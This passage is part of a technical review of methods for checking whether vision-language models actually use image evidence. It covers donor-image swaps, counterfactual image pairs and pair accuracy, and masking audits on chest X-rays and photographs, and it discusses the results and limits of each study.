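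They used Qwen2.5-VL-32B and synthetic pictures of coloured shapes in four quadrants. The conversation began with a question about which quadrant held, say, the only red triangle, and a fixed, correct reply. The model then had to count the blue objects in that quadrant (0, 1 or 2), reasoning before it answered. For each picture, the researchers made two donor images by recolouring objects in the quadrant so that the count became one of the other two values.

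They made the swap either just before the model wrote the first colour it needed or after its text contained enough colours to determine the count. On the 79 pictures where they could compare both points, the early swap made the model give the donor's count more often, for both donors, but they observed no increase with the late swap.

Two controls help to interpret the early effect. In the self-swap, the researchers replaced the stored numbers with a fresh copy computed from the same picture. The model's output was identical, token for token, in all 59 checks, so the replacement procedure did no damage. In the other control, a same-answer swap that they call an unrelated swap, they recoloured one object in a different quadrant, which left the correct count unchanged. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, with an interval from a 2.3-point rise to a 4.6-point fall. So inserting a different picture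 does not generally disrupt the answer, although a small effect remains possible.

In a simpler experiment in the same study, the researchers blocked the model's access to the stored image. Blocking access before the model wrote the colours lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, while blocking it afterwards did not lower accuracy at all. The early loss could have come from missing evidence or from the disruption of blocking access. But the early swap moved answers towards the donor's count, so the model must have been using the image's content at that point.

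The swap results suggest that the model uses the image until it has written down what it needs, then works from that text. Osaka and colleagues note another possibility: the later swap also comes after more reasoning, when the model may already have settled on an answer. Something besides the visible text also carried information about the image. When the researchers replayed the same 64 tokens of reasoning, blocking later access to the image lowered the score by 6 points if the model had been able to see the image while processing the question, and by 14 if it had not. The swap results come from one model on one synthetic task, so the timing may differ elsewhere.

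A study of longer conversations also supports this. In *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed stored image information between turns. Facts the model had already stated could survive in its stored text, but unstated facts did not survive reliably. For example, if a conversation about a picture of a table has mentioned only a red mug, the model may be unable to tell the time from a clock in the same picture after the image information is removed.

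A late swap is therefore a poor test of whether the answer depends on the image. A model can correctly count four chairs in the original image, write "four chairs", and ignore the donor image swapped in afterwards.

### Sensitivity before and after training

Researchers need to run image swaps on the model before and after training to connect the results with a score gain. Subtracting the change in swapped accuracy from the ordinary gain can exaggerate the role of images, as these invented numbers show.

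| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with own image | 50% | 60% |
| Correct with blank image | 35% | 35% |
| Original answer with donor image | 30% | 20% |
| Donor's answer with donor image | 20% | 40% |

With blank images, the image-dependent gain is 10 points, equal to the whole rise in accuracy. With donor images, the same subtraction gives 20 points, twice that rise. The extra 10 points appear because the model now follows wrong images more often. It may be reading images better, or it may rely more on whatever they seem to show, but the extra points are not a further gain on the benchmark. It is better to report how often the model follows the donor image alongside the accuracies than to reduce the results to one difference.

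Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, make a partial comparison of this kind, using ordinary "Instruct" models and "Thinking" versions that reason for longer. For each of 800 questions from four benchmarks, annotators used an image generator to make a near-identical picture with a different answer. Each model reasoned about one picture. The researchers then swapped in the other, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue. They marked the answer against the new picture, so here a model lost accuracy if it didn't adjust to the swap.

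Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct scored 17.9 points lower after the switch to a new picture than when it was given that picture from the start, and the Thinking version scored 48.3 points lower. For ERNIE-4.5-VL, the drops were 34.3 and 60.3 points, respectively. Thinking versions dropped more in every model family, and these versions included two reasoning variants of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Models did about equally well on both pictures when they were given them separately, so the drops didn't happen because the new pictures were harder.

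Shi and colleagues call this "saying without seeing", which fits the added sentence because the models mostly don't carry out the check it describes. This doesn't show that reasoning training made the models use images less when they first answered. Osaka and colleagues' late swap also had little effect, even though their model had used the picture earlier. Longer reasoning includes more text about the old picture, which could explain much of the difference between the versions. The models could also still see the change. When a user asked Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking in a new turn to look again, its accuracy on swapped pictures rose from 34.1% to 85.4%, close to the 88.8% it scored on those pictures alone.

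Swapping the images before the models began to reason would give a better comparison with the benchmark gain. Testing a single model before and after one round of training would also help, since Instruct and Thinking versions can differ in more than one way.

### Swaps that give the wrong impression

Some donor images leave the correct answer unchanged. On a yes-or-no test where 70% of the answers are "yes", a random donor has the same answer as the original 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that read every image perfectly would therefore lose only 42 points, and someone who expected a larger drop would wrongly conclude that it often ignored the image. Researchers can avoid this by choosing donors with a different answer, or at least by reporting how often the answers match.

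A model may also detect that the image doesn't belong with the question, as Gemma-4-26B seemed to when it refused most X-ray questions paired with the cat photograph. Such refusals show that the model can identify the subject of an image, but not that it can interpret X-rays well. As with blank images, a model that learns to refuse will show a larger drop in score even if it interprets images no better. Using an image from another item on the same topic makes such refusals less likely.

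Swapping in another item's image exposes text priors, answer-option cues and leaked captions, because a model that relies on them keeps its answer when the image changes. As with blank images, gains from format or better reasoning can be mistaken for better vision. If the new image is on the same topic, the swap can also catch a model that relies on the image's general subject.

Image swaps miss a shortcut that also gives the right answer for the donor image. In the invented dog benchmark, replacing an outdoor photograph with an indoor one changes the brightness along with the dog's surroundings. The brightness model therefore gives the donor's answer every time, as a model that finds the dog would, and has a perfect following rate. A same-answer swap doesn't distinguish the two models either, because every outdoor donor is bright. Distinguishing them requires an image in which the shortcut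 and the evidence disagree, such as a dog in a garden at night, and this benchmark has none.

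## Image pairs that differ in one answer-changing fact

A counterfactual pair is two images that differ in one fact, with one question whose correct answer depends on that fact. For the photograph of four chairs at a kitchen table, the second image might show the same kitchen with a fifth chair. Unlike most donor images in a swap, this second image has a known correct answer and keeps the same kitchen, lighting and camera angle. A model that relies on any of those instead of the chairs will give the same answer for both images.

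### Why ignoring the image scores zero

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which both answers are correct. For $N$ pairs,

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

where $C_{j,a}$ is 1 if the model answers correctly for the first image of pair $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $C_{j,b}$ is the same for the second image.

Ye and colleagues prove that a deterministic model that ignores the image always scores zero. It receives the same question with both images, so it gives the same answer each time. That answer can't be correct for both, so every product in the sum is 0.

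The proof requires that no answer counts as correct for both images. It would fail for images of four and five chairs if the marking program accepted any count within one of the truth. The proof also fails for a model that picks its answers at random. Suppose such a model gives the first image's correct answer with probability $p$ and the second's with probability $q$, whichever image it receives. Its expected pair accuracy is $pq$, which is at most 25% because $p + q$ can't exceed 1. Tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions reaches this maximum. On two-option questions, 25% is a safer reference than zero even for a deterministic model, because irrelevant details of the image may change its answer.

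Pair accuracy is stricter than ordinary accuracy, and one can't be calculated from the other alone. A model that answers 60% of the individual questions correctly could have a pair accuracy anywhere from 20% to 60%. If a model's successes on the two images were independent, a rise from 70% to 80% on individual questions would raise its pair accuracy from 49% to 64%. A 15-point gain in pair accuracy is therefore not directly comparable with a 15-point gain in ordinary accuracy on a benchmark.

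### Similar photographs with different answers

For the balanced VQA dataset, people found similar photographs with different answers to the same question. Later benchmarks used models for the search and gave credit only when several answers were all correct.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP, a set of 150 such pairs. Most open vision-language models at the time used the image encoder CLIP, so the researchers looked for images that CLIP encodes almost identically. They kept pairs whose CLIP encodings had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical, but whose encodings from DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, had a similarity below 0.6. They then wrote questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

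Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which implies at least 91.4% of the pairs. A model can score below chance by often giving the same answer to both images, since a pair counts only if both answers are correct. Ye and colleagues' blind test of MMVP is consistent with this. Without images, their 3B model answered exactly 50.0% of the questions correctly, which is the score a model gets if it always gives the same answer to both images in a pair. MMVP's pairs come from a search for one encoder's failures, so a low score on them is a poor estimate of how well a model sees in general.

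*NaturalBench* (2024) adds a second question to each image pair, with the answers reversed. The pairs come from photo collections and have captions that existing models had mixed up, and ChatGPT wrote the questions from those captions. The benchmark includes a question only if two human annotators, answering from the image, agreed on the correct answer. It has three scores. Question accuracy is the same as pair accuracy. Image accuracy requires correct answers to both questions about one image, which catches a model that says "yes" to anything about a bright photograph. Group accuracy requires all four answers to be correct.

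Pairing also removes imbalances that filtering leaves behind. MMStar excludes questions that language models could answer, but in its questions about emotions, "sad" is still three times as likely to be correct as "happy". In NaturalBench, each question has a different answer for each image in the pair. GPT-3.5, a text-only model, did no better than chance even after the researchers fine-tuned it on half of the questions and answers. GPT-4o, which received the images, scored more than 50 points below people, who scored above 90%. The researchers found that models often chose the same answer regardless of the image, which is still useful to know even though those models are now old.

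The four-answer rule still doesn't expose a joint shortcut. In the invented dog benchmark, which has the same layout as NaturalBench, the brightness model would get all four answers right. Two real photographs nearly always differ in many ways besides the fact in question, so researchers who want to control the difference have to make the images.

### One moved point and three levels of help

Ye and colleagues use a program to generate plots of labelled points. One plot has eight points, and the lowest, K8, is at (−1, −1). The question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate, so the correct answer is −1. The second image moves K8 to (6, −1) and changes nothing else. K8 is still the lowest point, but the correct answer is now 6.

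A model that finds K8 but mistakenly reads its y-coordinate answers −1 for both images. This answer is correct for the first image but wrong for the second, so testing the model on both exposes the error.

The researchers ask about the same scene with three levels of help.

| Level | Help in the question | Help in the image | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued readout | Names K8 | An arrow marks K8 | Read the coordinate |
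| Find-and-bind | Names K8 | None | Find K8, then read it |
| Discovery | Describes the lowest point | None | Work out which point it is, find it, then read it |

A separate question asks only for the label of the lowest point. Comparing the four results helps show where a model fails. On scenes with 20 points, a 7B model that the researchers had not yet trained named the right point 82.5% of the time but got its coordinate right in only 42.5% of the discovery questions. Accuracy was 62.0% when the question named the point and 61.0% when the arrow was added as well. The model therefore usually identified the lowest point but often misread its position.

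The K8 pair keeps the same target and moves it. In a second type of pair, the edit makes a different point the lowest, so the answer moves to that point. In the third type, the invariance pair, the image changes but the correct answer doesn't. For instance, a point near the top of the plot might move while K8 stays where it is. A model that changes its answer whenever anything moves will fail on this type of pair.

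Invariance pairs can't replace answer-changing pairs, because a model that can't see the images always gives the same answer to both and will sometimes be right by luck. An invariance pair should count as passed only if both answers are correct, since two identical wrong answers show only that the model is consistent. Together, the two kinds of pairs test whether an answer changes with the relevant fact and stays the same when other details change.

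### What ordinary training improved

Ye and colleagues built 1,200 answer-changing pairs to find out what training on an ordinary benchmark improves. The set has 600 pairs of plots with a named point, 300 pairs of plots with a marked point, and 300 pairs of tables in which the question gives the headers of the cell to read. Every model they tested without images scored zero, including two from other families. Human reviewers checked 60 of the pairs and confirmed them all.

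The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL for 100 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. The table gives pair accuracy before training and the gain in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The 3B gains are averages of three runs, and the 7B gains come from a single run.

| Task | 3B before | 3B gain | 7B before | 7B gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a marked point | 32.0% | 14.3 (10.2 to 18.8) | 67.3% | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.7) |
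| Find and read a named point | 45.5% | 1.8 (−0.7 to 4.4) | 76.8% | 3.5 (1.3 to 5.8) |
| Read a table cell | 86.7% | 1.9 (−0.2 to 4.2) | 99.3% | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.0) |

The same training raised the 3B model's accuracy on geometry problems by 23.8 points. The model became much better at reading a marked value but hardly better at finding a named point. Ye and colleagues conclude that a benchmark gain isn't evidence of better visual search, which is sound for this model. However, the marked and named points in the suite appear in different sets of plots, and the untrained 3B model did worse with the marked points, so the difference in gains may partly reflect the plots. Testing the trained models on the K8 scenes with and without the arrow would avoid this problem.

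The pattern also doesn't hold for the 7B model. It improved slightly at finding named points, and its score rose by 3.8 points on a freshly generated copy of that task, but its gain on marked points could be zero. On discovery, its accuracy on individual questions improved only in scenes with 8 points, from 66.0% to 76.5%. It stayed at 57.5% in scenes with 12 points and went from 47.0% to 46.0% in scenes with 20.

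These gains don't show that the skill came from the training images, since blind training improved the 3B model's reading of marked points almost as much.

### Losing a skill while the score stays up

In two longer runs, Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model, including its vision encoder, for 400 steps with real images. The table shows accuracy on the 601 Geometry3K test problems and pair accuracy on the 600 named-point pairs.

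| Training steps | Geometry, run 1 | Geometry, run 2 | Named point, run 1 | Named point, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% | 44.9% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

After training, geometry accuracy was more than 26 points higher in both runs, but pair accuracy was 4.8 points lower in one (95% interval for the loss: 1.7 to 8.2) and 4.2 points lower in the other (0.5 to 7.8). Someone who followed only the benchmark would have missed the loss. Ye and colleagues call this "grounding corrosion".

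The table also shows that geometry accuracy peaked at step 200 and then fell by 4 to 5 points, about as much as pair accuracy fell over the same steps. Part of the loss may therefore be a general decline from training too long, rather than visual ability falling as benchmark scores rise. The cause is unclear because these runs differed from the 100-step runs in training length, treatment of the encoder, problem selection and reward. A good first step would be to repeat them with a frozen encoder, which would show whether changes to the encoder are responsible.

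The loss also does not prove that the geometry gain was ungrounded. A model could get worse at finding K8 on a crowded plot while getting better at reading a triangle with labelled sides. To test the geometry gain itself, researchers would need pairs of geometry diagrams that differ in one answer-changing fact, such as whether a side is 3 or 5.

### Edited pictures that contradict expectations

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, applied the method to more natural images. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, pairs an ordinary picture with an edited one that contradicts what people would expect, such as a bird with an extra wing. It has 1,469 edited images in five domains:

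- existence, where the edit removes an expected part of an object
- counting
- fashion, where it changes the layout of a logo or monogram
- common objects, where it changes a familiar attribute such as colour
- medical scans, where the tumour region of one type of MRI scan replaces the same region in another type

Some originals are web photographs and others come from image generators, while the scans are real. The medical question is whether the tumour region matches the rest of the scan, and doesn't involve diagnosis.

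Sun and colleagues sort answers into three categories. A correct answer matches the image, a biased answer matches the usual expectation instead, and "other" covers vague or unusable answers. These categories give more information about an error than marking it wrong would. If the image shows a three-winged bird, an answer of two wings probably comes from the usual expectation, while an answer of five is more likely a miscount. The table averages the results of eight models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and six open models.

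| Domain | Correct on originals | Correct on edited images | Biased | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% | 3.9% |
| Counting | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% | 5.1% |
| Fashion | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 2.1% |
| Common objects | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% | 0.6% |
| Medical scans | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% | 6.2% |

Most errors on edited images were biased answers. This was clearest in counting, where GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.2% on the original images to 15.1% on the edited ones, with 84.5% of its answers biased. But on common objects it scored higher on the edited images (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%), so it didn't always follow expectations. The prompts also stated the usual expectation before asking the question. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the benchmark a stress test, and the rates of biased answers are probably higher than they would be with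 neutral questions.

A model can score highly on the original images without detecting the relevant detail, because it can answer that a bird has two wings without using the image. A biased answer to the edited image may therefore mean that the model detected the third wing but still gave the expected answer, or that it failed to detect the wing. Sun and colleagues added a crop of the relevant area to make the evidence easier to see. This raised accuracy by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 10.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, so poor visibility may explain some of the closed models' errors. The crop lowered the open models' average by 3.6 points. In counting, neither a crop nor an enlarged view helped on average.

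In another condition, models received both images at once and had to compare them. This differs from answering about one image, since noticing a difference can be enough to answer correctly. Average accuracy rose by 12.1 points in counting but fell by 17.4 points in existence.

PriVE-Bench scores each image separately, so its published results only set limits on pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gets both images right. For counting, pair accuracy can't exceed 17.0% on average. For existence, it must be at least about 37%, because the accuracies on the original and edited images add up to 137%. For medical scans, the two accuracies add up to less than 100% for all eight models, so each model might have got no pair entirely right. Gemma-3-12B scored 31.1% on the original scans and 66.8% on the edited ones, about what we would expect if it nearly always said that the regions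 didn't match. The medical scores therefore can't show that any of the models detected the swapped region.

The same problem would arise after training. If a model went from 83% to 70% on the originals and from 17% to 30% on the edited images, it might only have learned to expect odd pictures. If pair accuracy also rose, the explanation would have to involve something in the images.

### When the edit gives the answer away

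In most of PriVE-Bench, an edited image always contradicts the usual expectation. A model that noticed signs of editing, such as a blurred edge around a wing, could answer "something unusual" without counting. Existing models probably don't do this often, given their scores, but a model trained on many such pairs might learn it. Sun and colleagues filtered their images but don't rule out such artifacts. Invariance pairs would help, because a background edit would leave similar traces without changing the answer.

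Program-generated plots have no retouched edges, but they could contain less obvious traces that distinguish the two images of a pair. Ye and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to tell the images apart from their file sizes, image statistics and DINOv2 encodings. They set a limit of 0.55 on the classifiers' scores, where 0.5 is chance. Four of the six sets of discovery scenes stayed within the limit, and the other two slightly exceeded it, at 0.557 and 0.565, each in one of three repetitions. As the researchers note, passing the check means only that these classifiers found no such traces.

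An edit can also change more than the intended fact. An image generator that adds a leg to a dog may alter the dog's posture or shadow. *CounterCount* (2026), a dataset of pictures with unusual numbers of legs, ears or wheels, limits each edit to one region and provides human-verified counts. It also includes a mask of that region, so researchers can check whether anything outside it changed.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrors photographs instead of using an image generator, which swaps "left" and "right" in the answers. Mirroring keeps the overall brightness and the subject the same, so a model that relied on those would fail. But it also reverses any writing, and a cue beside the object moves to the other side with it. The study kept only pairs the model already answered correctly, in order to trace how information moves through the model. These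 pairs can't measure pair accuracy, because it would be 100% by construction.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) uses a different kind of pair, in which each image contradicts an accompanying document. In one item the image shows A and the text says B, and in the other the image shows B and the text says A. A model that always gives the text's answer gets both wrong, and one that always answers A gets one right. Because the text also changes, the proof that a model without the image scores zero no longer applies. A model could ignore the image and still score 100% by always choosing the answer the text doesn't give.

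Plots allow much tighter control than photographs, but it is unclear how far the results apply to other images. Finding K8 doesn't require recognising a partly hidden chair or judging which of two people is closer. Ye and colleagues leave photographs to future work. Their results suggest caution, since even on plots, reading marked points and finding named ones improved by very different amounts.

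### Shortcuts that change with the answer

Like image swaps, pair accuracy misses a shortcut that changes along with the correct answer. The table shows how three models would do on edited pairs from the invented dog benchmark. Both images in a pair have the same question.

| Pair | Uses only the question | Uses brightness | Finds the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog moves indoors, photograph gets darker | Fails | Passes | Passes |
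| Dog moves indoors, brightness stays the same | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Dog stays outdoors, photograph gets darker | Passes or fails, depending on its default answer | Fails | Passes |

The second pair breaks the link between brightness and the answer. The third, an invariance pair, changes only the suspected cue. Either pair reveals that the model relies on brightness, whereas the first makes the model look grounded.

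If the question and options are identical for both images, answer-changing pairs expose text priors, answer-option cues, leaked captions and memorised answers recognised from the text. They also expose image-side and joint shortcuts if the edit leaves the cue unchanged. They don't remove format gains and can enlarge them. The untrained 3B model gave a readable answer to about 83% of the geometry questions. If that rate held for each question in a pair, and unreadable answers occurred independently, about 68% of pairs would have two readable answers. Learning the format could then raise pair accuracy a lot without any change in vision.

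Invariance pairs detect reliance only on cues that the designer thought to vary. A designer who suspects that a model relies on brightness can darken the garden photographs, but a model that relies instead on the lead hanging by the door in every indoor photograph will still pass.

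## Masking objects, regions and single images

In masking tests, researchers hide the part of the image that contains the answer and check whether the model's answer changes. They only need to know where the evidence is, and don't have to guess which cue the model might be using.

Suppose the question is "What colour is the mug?" and the photograph shows a red mug on a kitchen table. If researchers cover the mug with a black rectangle and the model still answers "red", it got the colour from somewhere else, such as a text prior or a red kettle nearby. If the answer changes, the model may have been using the mug, but a black rectangle anywhere in the photograph might have had the same effect. Researchers therefore also hide an equally large region that doesn't matter to the question, such as a patch of wall, and subtract one rate from the other:

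$$\text{contrast} = p(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{relevant region hidden}) - p(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{irrelevant region hidden})$$

Both rates are usually computed on questions that the model answered correctly with the whole image. The contrast is zero for a model that doesn't use the image, or for one that any black rectangle disrupts equally.

### Nine systems on chest X-rays

Lotfinia and colleagues applied this design to chest X-rays. The June 2026 version of their audit has nine systems and 2,575 yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether an X-ray shows a particular finding. For some X-rays, radiologists had already drawn a box around the finding. The researchers blacked out either that box or a region of the same size elsewhere. In a third test, they swapped in another patient's X-ray with the same label for the finding. They defined three metrics:

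- The grounding rate is the share of correct answers that change when the box is black.
- The stability is the share of answers that stay the same when the other region is black.
- The swap survival rate, which the paper calls the unrelated-image answer rate, is the share of correct answers that stay the same after the swap.

The contrast is the grounding rate minus the share of answers that change under the irrelevant mask, or 100 minus the stability.

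| System | Accuracy | Grounding rate | Stability | Contrast | Swap survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.2% | 33.2% | 96.0% | 29.2 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 24.5% | 90.3% | 14.8 | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.9% | 17.5% | 90.1% | 7.6 | 78.7% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 60.1% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| RAD-DINO (no text) | 58.8% | 6.4% | 99.5% | 5.9 | 82.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 55.3% | 33.5% | 94.4% | 27.9 | 76.5% |
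| LLaVA-Med-7B | 51.4% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 45.5% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 43.0% | 40.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 | 84.5% |

The results for Mistral-Small-4-119B show why the second mask is necessary. Mistral has the highest grounding rate of the nine models, so with the relevant mask alone it would seem to use the image best. But it changed 11 of 25 answers (44%) when the rectangle covered an irrelevant region, compared with 10 under the relevant mask. These counts are small because Mistral rarely answered "Yes" and every masked X-ray showed the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues call the model unstable and draw no conclusions about its grounding.

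They put Gemma-4-26B, GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-32B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and RAD-DINO in the group that uses the image, and three systems in the group that does not. Two of those three received no image, so their zeros follow from the design. The third, LLaVA-Med-7B, received the X-ray but did not use it.

Accuracy does not reliably show which of these groups a model belongs to. On the questions that both answered, the text-only MedGemma-27B came within 5.7 points of Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate multimodal system. It also beat MedGemma-1.5-4B, which received the X-rays and had the second-highest contrast in the audit. On a second dataset, CheXpert, the gap between the text-only model and the best multimodal one grew to 8.6 points, and MedGemma-1.5-4B overtook the text-only model. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that the text priors that worked on the first dataset transferred less well than reading the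 image did.

A low grounding rate doesn't prove that a system answers from text. RAD-DINO consists of an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding, so it has no question wording to exploit. It can still learn how common a finding is, but otherwise it has only the image. Even so, hiding the marked region changed just 6.4% of its correct answers, which Lotfinia and colleagues attribute to features spread across the whole X-ray.

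### What the same-label swap can't show

In the swap test, the five systems that use the image kept 75 to 82% of their correct answers. The June version counts an answer as dependent on the image only if the swap changed it. A system that read every image perfectly would keep all its answers when each image was swapped for another with the same label, so this rule would count none of them as dependent on the image.

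Lotfinia and colleagues corrected this in a revised version with eight open models. Its main test swaps each X-ray for one with the opposite label. A perfect reader would change every correct answer after the swap, while the systems that use the image changed about half of theirs. The replacement X-rays were selected only by their label for the queried finding, so the changed answers may reflect the finding itself or something that often accompanies it, such as a medical device.

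The revision also changed two other results. In the June version, the text-only MedGemma was about as accurate as one radiologist on a set of 80 questions. Every correct answer in that set was "Yes", so a system that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100%. On a balanced set of 200 questions, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

The June version also reported that the multimodal image users were much more confident in grounded correct answers, the ones that changed under the relevant mask, than in other correct answers. But the second group included many questions that the researchers had never masked. For Gemma-4-26B, about 1,330 of the 1,580 answers in that group came from X-rays without a mask. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only masked questions, the difference reversed. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for answers that changed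 and 99.7% for those that didn't, so high confidence doesn't indicate that an answer depends on the marked region.

### Evidence outside the box

Many diseases leave signs in more than one place, so radiologists and models can still answer correctly when a black box covers the relevant region. The two radiologists who read the balanced set in the revised audit were told to judge from the rest of the X-ray when a rectangle covered the region they needed. One changed 38.4% of correct answers and the other 13.3%. The multimodal systems that use the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7%, so their rates look normal by this standard, even though they are far below 100%.

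Many of the boxes may also be misplaced. Two radiologists rated 120 of them. One judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that 47 did. They agreed on only 40. On the X-rays whose boxes one radiologist had rated as accurate, the two readers' grounding rates rose from 38.4% to 62.2% and from 13.3% to 24.4%, so misplaced boxes had probably lowered the rates on the full set.

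Box quality varied by disease. The raters accepted every box for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but almost none for edema (fluid in the lungs), which is usually too diffuse for one rectangle. Yet MedGemma-1.5-4B had a grounding rate of 69.7% on edema, among the highest in the June audit. The model may have relied on partial evidence inside the boxes, or the black rectangle over the lungs may have changed its answers for other reasons. A separate contrast for edema would help distinguish these explanations. However, four of the five systems that use the image changed no answers on atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) or lung opacity.

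Averaging over findings can also make comparisons between groups misleading. Gemma's grounding rate was 73.0% on X-rays taken from behind the patient and 25.1% on those taken from the front, which are mostly portable scans of sicker patients. The June version concludes that the model uses the image least where it matters most. The revision withdraws that conclusion because the two kinds of X-ray show different mixes of findings.

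### Findings that stay in the report

A radiology report describes several findings, so masking one disease can also affect what the model writes about another. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to test eight report-generating models. It adds disease labels to the bounding boxes in two chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, then compares the models' reports on the original and masked X-rays.

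Masking the region of a disease in a medical image can expose two kinds of failure. In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a disease after a mask has covered its visible signs. In a contextual shortcut, masking one disease makes the model miss another that occurs alongside it, even though the second disease's region is intact. For example, a model might stop reporting an enlarged heart once the fluid next to the lung is hidden.

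The contextual test is a useful addition because its second mask is placed over a likely cue, whereas masking an arbitrary patch shows only how disruptive a mask is. A black rectangle over a second disease can also be disruptive in itself, so researchers need to compare the resulting drop with the drop from an equally large mask over healthy tissue. The direct test has the same weakness as the grounding rate, because a model that still reports edema may be using evidence outside the box.

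Ruffini and colleagues found that the amount of shortcut behaviour varied considerably between models and between the two datasets. The models that wrote the best reports on unmasked X-rays were not always the best grounded, which agrees with the yes-or-no audit.

### Black outlines and replaced objects

In photographs, researchers can mask a single object more precisely. Lan and colleagues took questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a photograph, and kept only the questions about objects that were present. They used one program to locate the object and another to trace its outline. They then made three altered versions of each photograph. In the first they blackened the object's pixels, in the second the whole rectangle around it, and in the third they used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

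| Model | Original | Object black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | not reported |

Lan and colleagues suggest that the surrounding scene is enough to support the answer, but the high rates in the second column could also come from the object's outline, which remains when only its pixels are blackened. A black, glove-shaped patch at the end of a baseball player's arm is still easy to recognise. The rectangle hides the outline, and "yes" answers fell further for every model. It also hides some of the surroundings, so the difference between the two masks doesn't measure the effect of the outline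 alone.

Even with the rectangle, "yes" isn't clearly wrong. A glove could be behind it, and someone who saw a baseball player with one hand covered might reasonably guess that it was. The replacement test avoids this ambiguity because the glove is visibly gone and the correct answer is "no". All six models tested this way answered "yes" less often than with the rectangle, and for Qwen3-VL-8B the rate fell from 84% to 34%. Many of the "yes" answers given with the rectangle may therefore be guesses about what it hides, not failures to use the visual evidence. The "yes" answers that remain after replacement, between 27% and 63%, are better evidence that the models rely on the scene.

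Masking can also make "yes" less probable without changing a model's answer. The supplement by Lan and colleagues reports the margin between "yes" and "no", $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$. It averaged 4.56 on the original photographs, 2.20 with the object blacked out and 1.14 with the rectangle. These margins correspond to odds of about 96 to 1, 9 to 1 and 3 to 1 in favour of "yes". The object mask lowered the margin on 86% of the photographs, although most models still answered "yes". Where a model's probabilities are available, the margin is a more sensitive measure than the share of changed answers.

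Overall accuracy can also understate the effect of a mask. When Lan and colleagues blackened three quarters of each POPE photograph, including those without the object asked about, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 77%. The share of present objects it reported fell further, from 95% to 58%. Overall accuracy fell less because half the questions asked about absent objects, which a mask couldn't hide, and the model still correctly answered "no" to 96% of them.

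### When the mask itself changes the answer

Lan and colleagues did not also mask an irrelevant region of equal size, so their results don't show how many answers changed simply because part of the photograph was black. Researchers can't take pixels out of an image, so they usually blacken them. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain and colleagues (2022) showed that the blackened pixels can themselves bias an image classifier's prediction. Large black rectangles may be rare in a model's training data, and the model may treat one as an object or a pattern instead of as missing information.

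The contrast corrects for this bias only if the two masks are equally disruptive. A rectangle in the corner of an X-ray may cover little except background, while one over the lungs covers tissue that the model normally uses. In their revised version, Lotfinia and colleagues tried the irrelevant mask both in a corner and in a position closer to that of the relevant mask. The closer match lowered the contrast by 1.9 to 9.7 points. The contrast stayed above zero for every system that uses the image, so their main finding is fairly secure, but one as small as Qwen3-VL-32B's 7.6 points in June clearly depends on where the irrelevant mask goes. If a disease affects both lungs, placing that mask in the mirrored position can also hide real evidence.

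Jain and colleagues instead drop the masked patches from the input of a transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches. This avoids the black pixels, but the effect depends on when the patches are removed. Lan and colleagues deleted image tokens at random after the image encoder had processed the photograph. Deleting 75% of them lowered accuracy on POPE by only about 3% for two of the models. As they acknowledge, the encoder had already mixed information between patches, so a surviving token could still carry content from a deleted one.

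### Hiding all images but one

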